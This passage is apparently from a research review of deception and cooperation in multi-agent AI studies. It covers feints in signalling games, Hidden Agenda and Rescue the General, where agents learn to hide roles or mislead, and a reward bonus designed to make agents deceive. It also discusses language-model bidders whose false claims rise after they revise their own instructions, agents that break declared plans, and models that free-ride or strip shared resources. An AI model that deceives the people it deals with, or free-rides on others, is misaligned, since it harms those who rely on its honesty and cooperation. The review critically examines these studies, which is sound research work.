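In the two-move game of the signaller and the follower, a feint is a move away from the goal. The signaller earns v = 0.4 for an honest move and 1 whenever the follower picks the wrong side. Whether a feint is deceptive depends on how the signaller came to make it and on what the follower expects.

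Suppose first that the follower has trained only with honest signallers and always follows. It now meets a broken signaller that never registers the goal and moves at random. Half the time, this signaller sends the follower the wrong way and benefits. If we ignore that the signaller has no belief about the goal, this behaviour meets the standard based on effects. It fails the other standards because nothing selected these moves for misleading anyone.

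A working signaller trained against the same trusting follower learns to feint every time, because feinting earns more. If the follower were certain to pick wrongly whatever happened, an honest move would earn 1.4 and the signaller would switch to honesty. The feint therefore meets all three standards. To learn it, the signaller needs only a training algorithm that favours whichever move earns more, although Chen and colleagues write that successful feinting takes a deep understanding of the opponent's psychology.

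In equilibrium, the signaller's moves reveal nothing about which side is correct, and a follower that accounts for this still assigns each side equal probability. It often picks the wrong side, but it has no false belief about the odds.

Under the behavioural definition of belief, however, a follower that picks left believes that the goal is on the left, even if it is only guessing. It acts as though it had seen the goal there, and it would have picked right if it had seen the goal on the right. Every feint that leads to a wrong guess then counts as intentional deception.

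| Signaller and follower | Effects | Selection | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signaller moves at random, follower trusts it | Yes | No | No |
| Signaller has learned to feint, follower trusts it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both play the equilibrium | No | No, only for concealment | Yes, if a guess is a belief |

An experimenter could test whether the follower is guessing or believes the signaller by sometimes offering it 0.6 to sit out. A follower that thinks it has an even chance of earning 1 should accept, and one that trusts the signaller should refuse. Without such a test, the equilibrium behaviour is better described as concealment than as deception.

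### Hidden Agenda

The feint has one signaller, one follower and two moves. *Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2022) studies a much more complex game, modelled on the video game *Among Us*. Four crewmates and one impostor move around a spaceship. The crewmates collect fuel cells from rooms in the corners and deposit them in the centre. The impostor tries to stop them with a short-range beam that freezes a crewmate for the rest of the game. The impostor knows everyone's role, while each crewmate knows only its own.

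Each player sees an 11-by-11 window of squares, most of them in front of the player. The players vote every 200 steps, or sooner if a crewmate outside the beam's range sees the impostor freeze somebody. A vote lasts 25 steps, during which players can see one another's votes and change their own. Anyone with votes from at least half the active players at the end goes to jail.

The crew wins by depositing enough fuel or jailing the impostor. The impostor wins when only one crewmate is still active. If neither side has won after 3,000 steps, the game is a draw. Each winner receives a reward of 4 and each loser receives −4. Players also receive smaller rewards during the game, with 0.25 for picking up or depositing fuel, 1 to the impostor for freezing a crewmate, and −1 to the crewmate it freezes.

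The researchers tested two kinds of agent, with ten runs of a billion steps for each. The plain agent used the A3C algorithm and had a memory. For the other, they changed the training in two ways:

- The part of the network that estimates how well a game is going received the players' true roles and distances.
- An auxiliary loss, which is an additional training objective, rewarded the network for predicting every player's role from its memory.

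The agents had none of this hidden information when they chose their actions.

| Usual outcome after training | Plain agent | Modified agent |
|---|---|---|
| Crew wins by vote | 0 runs | 3 runs |
| Crew wins by completing the task | 0 runs | 2 runs |
| Impostor wins by freezing the crew | 10 runs | 5 runs |

If the two kinds of agent were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large between them only about 3% of the time. Kopparapu and colleagues explain that once one side wins efficiently, the other gets too little useful experience to find a counter-strategy.

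The rewards also make it hard for the crew to start learning. A crewmate that has identified the impostor gains little unless enough others vote the same way, and early in training they don't. The impostor earns a reward as soon as it freezes someone. The auxiliary loss gives each crewmate feedback on its guesses about roles, whatever the rest of the crew does. In the runs where the crew learned to win, these guesses improved early in training.

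Working out who is hostile can therefore be useful in a game even if agents can't learn to do it from reward alone. The experiment doesn't show that the auxiliary loss made the difference, because the researchers introduced it together with another change. Each agent also kept the same role and co-players throughout training, so the crew may have learned to recognise one impostor's habits.

The impostor's victories are weak evidence of deception, because an impostor can win by freezing crewmates quickly without misleading anyone. Also, under the behavioural definition, a crewmate that would act the same way whoever the impostor was has no belief about roles, so nobody can deceive it about them. The plain crewmates sometimes voted the impostor out, so they may have had some belief about roles.

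In some runs, the impostor learned to freeze only crewmates who were alone, which stopped the others from finding out what it had done. Training seems to have selected for concealment. The impostor could have learned this because witnessed attacks start a vote, without representing what a witness would believe.

Kopparapu and colleagues also describe an episode in which the impostor followed a crewmate and tried to freeze it but missed. The players couldn't tell which of the two had attacked, and they jailed the crewmate. The impostor benefited from their mistake, but its missed shot was not a deliberate trick. When it attacked again and failed, its target immediately voted against it and the crew won.

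### Rewarding deception directly

Other researchers have rewarded agents for misleading others. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) introduces the game Rescue the General. In its main version, four blue players know which direction the general is in and must work together to drag it off the map. One red player must find and shoot the general, and one green player harvests trees. Only the red player can see which team each player is on.

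During training, red received a bonus of −log ρ for each action, where ρ measures how much the action gives red away to an observer:

ρ = π_red(a) / Σ_z π_z(a) P(z)

Here π_z(a) is the probability that a player with role z would take action a, and P(z) is the observer's prior probability that the player has role z. By Bayes' rule, the observer should multiply its belief that the player is red by ρ.

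Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a player is red. If a red player would shoot in this situation half the time and other players 5% of the time, then ρ is 0.5/(0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05), or about 3.6. Shooting raises the observer's suspicion to 71%, and red loses 1.3. Suppose instead that red walks towards a tree, which a red player would do 10% of the time and other players 40%. Then ρ is about 0.29, suspicion falls to 6%, and red gains 1.2.

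Aitchison and colleagues call this Bayesian belief manipulation. Red doesn't know what the observer has seen, so during training a separate network estimates what the observer thinks red would do in each role. Red loses little by shooting at the general if blue doesn't realise the general is there. The researchers built this reasoning about another player's beliefs into the training and discarded the separate network afterwards.

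Aitchison and colleagues trained four groups of agents with the bonus and four without. Blue players gave each player's true role an average probability of 0.62 in the groups with the bonus and 0.71 in those without it. The researchers calculate that a player who knew only the size of each team would average 0.66, and conclude that red made blue's observations worse than useless. Each average is uncertain by 0.07 or 0.08, which is too much to support that conclusion. Red's average score rose from −8.7 without the bonus to −7.2 with it, on a scale where a loss is −10 and a win is 10.

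Blue's role predictions came from a separate network from the one that chose its actions, so although they show that red became harder to identify, they don't show that blue acted on a false belief. Blue took longer to learn a winning strategy against red players with the bonus, but eventually did just as well.

Without the bonus, red did not learn to hide its role. Deception may not have been worthwhile, or it may have been hard to learn. The higher score with the bonus suggests that difficulty was at least part of the reason. Surprisingly, green became increasingly deceptive without a bonus. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red was imitating green, which made blue hostile to green players and gave green a reason to disguise itself. If so, this is the study's best example of deception emerging, but they didn't test the explanation.

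Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, used a simpler task called physical deception. A blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal, and a red agent that doesn't know follows blue. Red gets trapped if it reaches the fake landmark. They trained one version of blue to reach the goal and another that also earned reward when red was near the fake landmark. The second version learned to lead red to the fake landmark before going to the goal itself.

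They then retrained this version with the same reward and an added objective they call self-other overlap. This objective made blue's internal activity when red was nearby more like its activity when red was absent, while keeping its movements close to what they had been. Afterwards, blue behaved more like the version that had never had a reason to mislead red. The average overlap also distinguished the original honest and misleading agents almost perfectly.

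The overlap may have measured how much blue responded to red, not how honest blue was. The honest agent could ignore red, but the misleading one had to track whether red was following. A helpful agent that waited for red to catch up would also have less overlap, and the retraining might make it stop waiting.

Sahbane and colleagues found a similar problem with a method that trains the signaller as if its action couldn't affect the other player. This made the army honest, but in the number game the signaller learned nothing, because it could earn reward only by influencing the other player. They found the best honest policy in both games by instead checking each new policy and rejecting the deceptive ones. Their check tries every possible situation, so it would be impractical in a game like Hidden Agenda.

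Carauleanu and colleagues also tested language models with a story in which a burglar asks which room holds an expensive object. In the story, the model wants to steal the object and keep anyone else from stealing it. Three models pointed to the wrong room 74%, 100% and 100% of the time, and asking them to be honest made almost no difference. Retraining them to process questions about the burglar more like questions about themselves reduced these figures to 17%, 9% and 3%. The original answers show that the models could mislead someone when the story gave them a motive, but not that they would do so unprompted.

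Whether deception emerged in these studies depends on what the agents earned reward for.

| Environment | Rewarded | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| Physical deception | The partner being near the fake landmark | To lead the partner there |
| Rescue the General, with the bonus | Making others less sure of one's role | To be harder to identify |
| Rescue the General, without it | The team's own goal | Red did not hide its role, but green increasingly did |
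| Hidden Agenda | Winning, and freezing crewmates | In some runs, to freeze only isolated crewmates |

In the first two rows, the agents learned how to mislead, but the researchers had designed the rewards to encourage it. The signaller's payoffs are similar to those in physical deception because it earns a point when the follower makes a mistake. A reward defined without reference to the other player's beliefs or mistakes would give better evidence that deception is emergent, and the two experiments with such rewards had mixed results.

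### Language models in games

Researchers can usually have language models play a game without training them on it first. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-based games of *Among Us* with Llama 3.2, a 2024 model. Each game had four to eight players, including at least one impostor that could kill crewmates. When a player reported a body or called a meeting, the players talked for three rounds and then voted on whom to eject.

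Another model, Gemini, sorted the players' statements into types of deception:

| Type | Share |
|---|---|
| Equivocation (vague or evasive language that misleads) | 91.2% |
| Falsification (saying something known to be false) | 2.2% |
| Concealment (leaving out relevant facts) | 0.7% |
| Missing or impossible to classify | 6.0% |

On a sample of 50 statements, Gemini's labels matched those of human coders 86% of the time, more often than the coders' labels matched each other. But the scheme has no category for honest statements, and the researchers applied it to crewmates as well as impostors. Equivocation was the most common label for both roles. Because crewmates had nothing to hide, much of what Gemini labelled as equivocation was probably just vague talk.

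None of the types of deception predicted who won. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections. The researchers attribute this to social pressure, but games with more ejections also have more meetings, and therefore more statements of every kind. The low rate of falsification is more informative, because these impostors won more often than the crew while seldom telling outright lies.

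*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave models a stronger reason to lie. In each of 50 scenarios, two bidders competed for a contract. Each had a private profile of its abilities, costs and deadlines, and the client saw only what the bidders said. GPT-4o acted as the client and also as an auditor that had access to the profiles and counted false claims. The bidders were six models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

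After a session, each bidder reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions once. The averages below are for bidders that had neither permission to deceive nor instructions to be honest.

| Average over the six models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 88% | 94% |
| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Turns containing a false claim | 48% | 63% |

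One round of revision can't establish Ying and colleagues' conclusion that deception emerges as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that no alternative can displace once it is common. The bidders were also already making false claims in 88% of sessions before any revision. Their wins rose about sixfold while their false claims increased by a tenth, so most of the improvement may have come from more persuasive bids.

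The comparison with honest bidders doesn't settle this either. When the researchers told bidders to reflect on how to win honestly, Gemini won every time. But Gemini and Kimi K2 made more than five false claims per session, more than after unguided reflection. The paper describes this as a downside of making honesty persuasive, although it defines the measure as a count of deceptive claims.

Ying and colleagues examined the bidders' written reflections to show that the false claims were deliberate. Gemini chose deception in 80% of turns and Qwen in 60%. When asked to assess their own statements, the bidders identified every deceptive one, except after a round of reflection that encouraged deception. This is some evidence that the false claims weren't simple errors. But a model might not detect a false claim until afterwards, when it compares its bid with its profile. Riemer and colleagues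 also found that a model's statements about a game may not match how it plays.

A better test would vary the client's needs and keep the bidder's profile the same. Suppose a bidder needs eight weeks to do a job. If it promises six weeks only to clients who need the work done in six, the false claim depends on the incentive, as the selection standard requires. If it promises six weeks to every client, it may just be careless with numbers.

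### What a broken declaration shows

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) placed 20 GPT-5 mini agents in a network where each had about five neighbours. For up to 40 turns, the agents built industry and armies, attacked neighbours and used up a shared environment. An attack succeeded only if the attacker had the larger army. In most runs, agents also declared which neighbour, if any, they would attack on the next turn.

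The researchers compared about 18,700 declarations with what the agents then did, and counted three kinds of mismatch as lies. In a bluff, the agent declares an attack and doesn't make one. In a diversion, it declares an attack on one player and attacks another. In a backstab, it promises peace and attacks.

| Share of all declarations | No permission to lie | Permission to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest | 44% | 65% |
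| Diversions | 17% | 34% |
| Backstabs | 0.4–2% | 0.4–2% |

Most of the remaining dishonest declarations were bluffs. Bhandary and colleagues conclude that deception emerged without permission and that agents avoid outright betrayal. But their measure doesn't show what an agent planned when it made its declaration, and an agent can break a declaration for several reasons.

An agent that declares an attack and doesn't carry it out may have lied, or it may have changed its plan. Runs with declarations averaged 334 attacks, or at least four for every ten chances to attack, so an agent often faced a different situation by the next turn. A neighbour that heard the threat might have built up its army, making the attack pointless. The researchers would record this as a bluff, even though the agent meant the threat and the neighbour acted on it.

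The third possibility is inconsistency. The model makes a new decision each turn, and its choices are partly random. If two neighbours are equally good targets, an agent might name one and attack the other half the time without meaning to mislead anyone. Forgetting is a less likely cause because the agents could see their previous declarations, but they didn't have to act on them.

The rarity of backstabs does not rule out inconsistency. Careless agents should break promises of peace too, and these agents may have done so often, because the percentages are shares of all declarations. If agents promised peace in only 4% of their declarations, a backstab rate of 2% would mean that they broke half of those promises.

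Comparing agents with and without permission to lie gives better evidence of intent. Random choices should cause about as many mismatches in either case, so they can't easily explain the 21-point rise with permission. Changed plans might explain some of it, because agents with permission also attacked more often. The comparison suggests that models lie more when told they may, but it doesn't show how much of the original 44% was lying.

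Showing agents their neighbours' records of truthfulness reduced backstabs but left the overall rate of mismatches about the same. If the other mismatches were calculated lies, we might expect fewer of them when neighbours could see who had lied before. The paper also doesn't report whether neighbours believed the false declarations or whether the agents that made them gained anything, so the results don't meet even the standard based on effects.

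Three changes to the experiment would help to distinguish the explanations.

| Change | Planned lie | Changed plan | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent privately records its plan when it declares | The plan contradicts the declaration | The plan matches | The plan may or may not match |
| The agent acts before anything else changes | It still breaks the declaration | It keeps the declaration | It still breaks some declarations |
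| The agent knows that nobody will see its declaration | Its declarations become more truthful | No improvement | No improvement |

The last change gives the clearest test because a private plan is useful only if the model acts on it. The test also follows the definition of intention, since a declaration that nobody sees can't affect what the neighbours do. If the agents still broke about 44% of their declarations, very few of those mismatches could have been attempts to mislead.

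## Do the findings carry over to language models and to people?

A reinforcement learner in Commons Harvest starts by moving at random, so whatever it later does with the apples and the beam comes from the rewards it earned there. A language model usually plays without any training on the game, but its training text already included discussions of overfishing, broken promises and the prisoner's dilemma. It usually receives the game as text instead of pixels, and its weights stay fixed while it plays, so it can adapt only through its prompt and notes.

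It is hard to tell why a language model cooperates or fails in these games. It may cooperate because it has worked out that cooperation leads to a higher reward, or because it has recognised a famous game and given the answer that appeared most often in its training data. When it fails, it may have misjudged its partners or simply misread a map drawn in letters and numbers.

Findings can carry over to new partners, to new rules, or to life outside games. Researchers have tested new partners the most, and some of those partners were people. Tests with new rules are recent and small. Both kinds of test measure behaviour only inside games, so they give only indirect evidence about life outside games.

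### The wording of the game

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had copies of GPT-5.2 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with each other. Each player scored 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 5 and the other scored 0. The prompts all described the player as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff, and differed only in whether this description was laid out as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. Over 30 runs of each version, players given the bulleted list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than players given the paragraph.

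The model also played against a program that always cooperated. It earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the paragraph. Against this program, cooperating earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so the model must have defected in nearly every round with the table and cooperated in nearly every round with the paragraph.

The gap between layouts was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. Describing the same payoffs in moral terms raised GPT-5.2's cooperation, but changing how the prompt displayed earlier rounds made little difference. It would have been hard to predict which of these changes mattered, and a researcher who tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that layout had almost no effect.

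The names of the moves can matter as much as the layout. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) tested four open models from 2024 in 50-round games. When asked only for a move, the three larger models cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma. They still did so when the researchers removed the game's name or rescaled the payoffs, but not when neutral labels replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect".

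The researchers then generated 48 games with random payoffs and neutral labels. No model cooperated consistently in any of the dilemmas among them, which suggests that the earlier cooperation was mostly a response to a word. The models also weren't good at finding equilibria, and even the best model came close to one in only 42% of the games.

Researchers can guard against this by naming the options with random letters, such as J and F, and presenting them in random order, as *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) does across 38 games. They can also vary the language of the prompt. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that models with lower penalties in an English version of the prisoner's dilemma tended to have higher penalties in Vietnamese.

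A model may still recognise a game by its payoffs when neutral labels replace the usual terms. A more thorough precaution is to change the rules so often that the ones a model faces can't have been in its training data.

### New rules in OpenSocialJax

*OpenSocialJax*, from October 2026, does this with two games based on Cleanup and Commons Harvest. In OpenCleanup, agents need tools to clean the river. Waste comes in five colours and three shades, and agents have to lighten dark waste in stages before they can clear it. They make a tool by visiting two tool stations in order. Seven of the 16 possible pairs make a working tool, each with a different effect. The effects move to different pairs between episodes, so there are 57,657,600 possible sets of rules. An agent can find out what a pair does only by firing at waste.

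OpenHarvest has apples of five colours that pass through three stages of ripeness. For each colour, one hidden ordering ranks the stages by reward, and another ranks them by how quickly they lead to regrowth. Each of the ten orderings has six possibilities, so there are 6¹⁰, or 60,466,176, sets of rules.

An episode has five trials of up to 400 steps, all with the same map and rules. Five agents play, and in the main experiment they are separate copies of one model. Each agent sees an 11-by-11 window and its own score, and cannot send messages. A program records what the agent's own actions have revealed about the rules. The agent also writes notes for itself, which it condenses into a short list at the end of each trial. The researchers tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna and five open models.

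The models learned rules. Almost all of them earned more in the second trial of OpenCleanup than in the first. In the first trial, Claude Opus 5.5's agents spent 31% of their steps testing tools, and the team ate its first apple around step 157. In later trials, they hardly tested anything and ate the first apple around step 47. The interface was partly responsible, because the program kept the records that a reinforcement learner would have to hold in memory.

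Even though the agents knew the rules, the work became less evenly shared over the trials for every model except Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest, which was still learning to use the tools. The researchers measured this with the effective number of cleaners, 1/Σᵢ sᵢ², where sᵢ is agent i's share of the team's cleaning. It is 5 if all five agents clean equally and 1 if one agent does everything. If one agent does 60% and the others 10% each, it is 1/(0.36 + 4 × 0.01), or 2.5.

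A fall could just mean that a team has found its best cleaners, so the researchers also looked at the total amount of cleaning. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning and returns high, which fits a division of labour. GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less and earned less in later trials, which fits free-riding. One GPT-6-Luna agent wrote, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

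In OpenHarvest, every team ate the last apple before the trial was over. The agents knew from their prompt that a patch eaten bare never grows back. A team that knows the trial ends at step 400 should finish the apples just before then, so running out isn't in itself a failure. But the GPT models and the open models stripped the orchard early in every trial and did not improve. Claude Opus 5.5's orchards lasted much longer, especially in the second trial, but then ran out sooner as its agents came to believe that the others would take whatever they left.

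| Model | Payoffs known by the end | Apples eaten at the best-paying stage | Points per apple | Return per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76% | 72% | 0.84 | 13.5 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 78% | 52% | 0.73 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 46% | 0.69 | 9.3 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 63% | 42% | 0.66 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 37% | 0.62 | 8.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73% | 37% | 0.63 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69% | 37% | 0.61 | 8.4 |
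| Gemma 4 31B | 71% | 35% | 0.61 | 8.3 |

GPT-6-Sol knew as much about the payoffs as Claude Opus 5.5 but ate far more of its apples at the wrong stage. Dividing return by points per apple suggests that Claude Opus 5.5 ate roughly 16 apples and the others 13 or 14. Its lead over most of the other models therefore came more from eating apples at the right time than from eating more of them. A higher return here only partly reflects better cooperation.

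In 2024 Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published GovSim, a simulation of communities that live off a common resource. *OpenSocialJax* recounts that societies of language-model agents often depleted that resource. The models of 2026 are much more capable, but depletion of shared resources is still a problem.

An older finding carried over less well. Reinforcement learners in Commons Harvest eventually saved their apples by driving one another away with a beam. OpenHarvest has a beam too, but *OpenSocialJax* reports no similar recovery of the apples, and one agent noted that hitting the greediest player once or twice had not stopped it. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. The original beam removed its target for 25 steps, whereas in OpenHarvest the target loses 12 steps and has to walk back. The reinforcement learners also had thousands of episodes to discover the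 tactic, and the language models had five trials.

These results come from three seeds per model, each with one set of rules and one map. All the models faced the same three seeds, which makes comparing them fairer but doesn't show how they would do on the other 60 million or so. The models also ran with different amounts of reasoning. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran with none because its reasoning often became too long.

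The instructions also matter. In the prompts, the researchers told each agent that only the apples it ate itself would count toward its score. To draw Schelling diagrams, they added instructions telling GPT-6-Luna agents to care either about the whole group or only about their own score. In both games, teams of five agents told to care about the group earned more than teams of five told to be selfish. The free-riding in the main experiment is therefore evidence of how models pursue an individual score, but it doesn't show what they would do if asked to look after an orchard.

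### New partners for language models

The same study put five different models in one team. In OpenCleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped cleaning. The river stayed productive, and this team collected more apples than any team of identical models except the all-Claude one. But Claude Opus 5.5 earned far less than it had among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned the least gained the most.

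In OpenHarvest, it stopped leaving apples to regrow, and the mixed team emptied the orchard as fast as teams made up of the other models. After the fourth trial, its agent wrote, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast." Its restraint among copies of itself had depended on their restraint. Giving up was a reasonable response to its new partners, although it helped bring about the outcome the agent expected.

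The Concordia contest tested new partners on a larger scale, though with a much weaker model. Its games take place entirely in text. An agent writes what it wants to do, and another language model, the Game Master, decides what happens and tells each agent what it observes. Smith and colleagues describe the five settings:

- In Pub Coordination, friends with different favourite pubs try to end up in the same one, and a pub may unexpectedly be closed.
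- In Haggling, fruit merchants bargain over prices.
- In Labor Collective Action, workers choose each day between striking for higher wages and earning a day's pay.
- In State Formation, two villages threatened by raiders negotiate an alliance that their own people have to accept.
- In Reality Show, contestants talk and then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma or the stag hunt.

Entrants wrote the code around a model, such as its memory and the questions it had to answer before acting, but did not train the model itself. Every entry ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024, so richer teams could not buy a better score. The 25 final entries faced 14 scenarios the organisers had held back, sometimes as the majority and sometimes as visitors among unfamiliar characters.

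On a scale where 0 is the worst possible score in a scenario and 1 the best, the entries averaged 0.43. Only five did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, called the rational agent. Persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario called for them.

The last round gives better evidence of how entries handle new partners. The five best entries and the baseline played one another, and the order changed almost completely. The entry that had ranked first finished last, below the baseline, and the one that had ranked fourth won. The contest's Elo ratings can be noisy when players are close in strength, but three other ways of counting the results gave the same top three. Success among characters designed by the organisers therefore did not reliably predict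 success among other strong entries.

The low scores are weaker evidence about language models in general. Gemma sometimes produced text irrelevant to the situation, and several entrants reported much better scores on the practice scenarios, which suggests that they had tuned their agents too closely to those scenarios. The scoring also relied on a language model, so a low score could come from a lack of social skill, from a small model producing irrelevant text, or from how the scoring model evaluated the outcome.

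### Changing the game instead of the player

The Concordia entrants tried to build agents that would cooperate better in a given situation, whereas *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the agents the same and changed the situation. It used the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by slightly undercutting the other's price. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. Each was prompted to maximise its own points.

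In one-shot games with no further rules, all the players except GPT-4o defected almost every time. The researchers then tried four mechanisms that, in theory, let selfish players sustain cooperation. They are easiest to follow in the prisoner's dilemma, where the payoffs were R = 2, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 3.

After each round, there is an 80% chance of another with the same partner. A player that stops cooperating gains 1 immediately. If its partner then defects permanently, the player loses 1 per round for an average of four more rounds.

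In the reputation setting, each player gets a new partner every round but can see what that partner did in recent rounds. In a fuller version, the player can also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.

Players may let a mediator choose their move according to a public plan. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. The table gives one player's payoffs. Whatever the other player does, delegating is never worse than choosing to cooperate or defect oneself.

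| | Other player delegates | Other player defects | Other player cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Defect | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Players can make contracts, in which they agree on payments that depend on what they do. If a defector has to pay the other player 2, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. Cooperation is then the better move whatever the other player does.

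The models had to design and vote on the mediators and contracts themselves. The results below combine all four dilemmas, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
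|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Reputation, simple version | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column is encouraging because competition between models usually worsens a dilemma, as it did here without a mechanism. However, no model learned anything in this simulation. The population cooperated more because models that handled the mechanism badly became rare.

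Reputation, the mechanism that matters most when partners keep changing, did surprisingly badly. Under it, the models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Extra information about past partners made the results worse. Tewolde and colleagues contrast this with a 2001 experiment by Martin Dufwenberg and others, in which people tended to give more when third parties returned their generosity than when the recipients did. That experiment used a different game, but the contrast is a reason not to treat these models as stand-ins for people.

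Unlike repetition, contracts and mediators work only if somebody can enforce them. The models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is because it is simple or appears so often in training data. All four dilemmas are also matrix games. Tewolde and colleagues leave sequential social dilemmas to future work, so it is not yet known whether a contract would have stopped the agents in OpenHarvest from depleting the apples. To write one, the agents would at least need to be able to talk and to agree on what counts as taking too many.

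### Playing with people

Most of the evidence on play between people and trained agents comes from the cooking game Overcooked. Micah Carroll and colleagues introduced it as a test in 2019, in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, and found that agents trained in self-play coordinated very well with their training partners but badly with people. Much of the later research has tried to close this gap by training agents with more varied partners, usually in the same kitchen layout used for the test.

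Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, changed the partner and the kitchen together. Their method has two stages:

1. They train a group of agents in self-play, each across many randomly generated kitchens. They keep early, middle and late versions of each agent, so the group includes clumsy partners as well as skilled ones.
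2. They freeze this group and train a new agent to work with its members, again across many kitchens. The new agent also has to predict what the kitchen will look like after the next step, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner.

In the experiment, 73 people played a short game with each of six kinds of agent in two standard kitchens. Teams with the new agent scored significantly higher than teams with any of the others, even though it had never seen the kitchens and four of the other kinds had trained in them. People also rated the new agent as more adaptable and less frustrating.

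A simpler task helps to explain why both kinds of variety were needed. Two agents on a grid earn a reward only if they go to the same one of two goals. Agents trained with the goals in fixed places failed when the goals moved. Agents trained in self-play with moving goals handled new positions but did worse with unfamiliar partners. When both the positions and the partner were new, they scored about half as much as the new agent.

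This is good evidence that agents can transfer to new human partners and new places at once, but not that they can transfer to new rules. In Zhang and colleagues' formal definition, the environments share the same actions, rewards and transition rules, and differ only in how they start. An agent trained in many kitchens therefore hasn't had to work out a new goal.

Smaller results suggest that a gap with people remains. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that when 40 people each played with an agent, the teams generally scored lower than teams of two agents. It attributes this to differences in people's experience with Overcooked. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people improved from episode to episode as they worked out a shared strategy, while the scores of person-agent pairs stayed level. People paired with an agent also tended to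 deliver the soup themselves instead of loading onions, though this made no difference to the score. The level scores may mean that the agent was competent from the start, but they also mean that playing together brought these pairs no measurable improvement.

Language models may have a similar weakness. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), the opponent in a repeated prisoner's dilemma switched strategies partway through. The models detected the change but adapted to it less well than people did.

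Standard Overcooked has neither hidden information nor mixed incentives. The experiment in which 120 people played Cleanup had mixed incentives, but people and agents played in separate groups, so it compared their behavior without testing how they would treat each other.

### Outside the game

Unlike ordinary life, every game in these studies comes with a definition of success, a list of possible actions and, in most cases, an instruction to maximise a score. A strike in Concordia looks more like life than a grid of apples does, but a language model decides what follows from each worker's choice. An agent may therefore succeed there because it understands labour disputes or because it writes text that leads another language model to generate a favourable outcome.

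The results with new partners and new rules also give some reason to doubt that skills would transfer much further. The leading Concordia entry came last when only its opponents changed. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped conserving apples when its teammates changed, even though the rules and maps stayed the same. Moving from a game to a workplace would change the partners, the rules and the goal at once.

Ye and colleagues propose matching the amount of checking to the strength of the claim. A simulation that only suggests a hypothesis needs modest checks, such as running it with more than one prompt, seed and model. A claim about why groups cooperate needs more, and advice on policy needs the most, because readers may treat the simulated effect as a prediction. Their own results suggest that someone who used GPT-5.2 agents to test a rule for sharing a fishery might find that the villagers cooperate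 or act selfishly depending on whether their descriptions were in paragraphs or bullet points.

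## Rules for building and reporting an informative environment

Ellis and colleagues tested an agent that couldn't see the battlefield and found that some StarCraft battles don't require seeing it. Most rules for a good experiment are checks like this one, each ruling out a particular simpler explanation of the agents' behavior.

### Rules for the game

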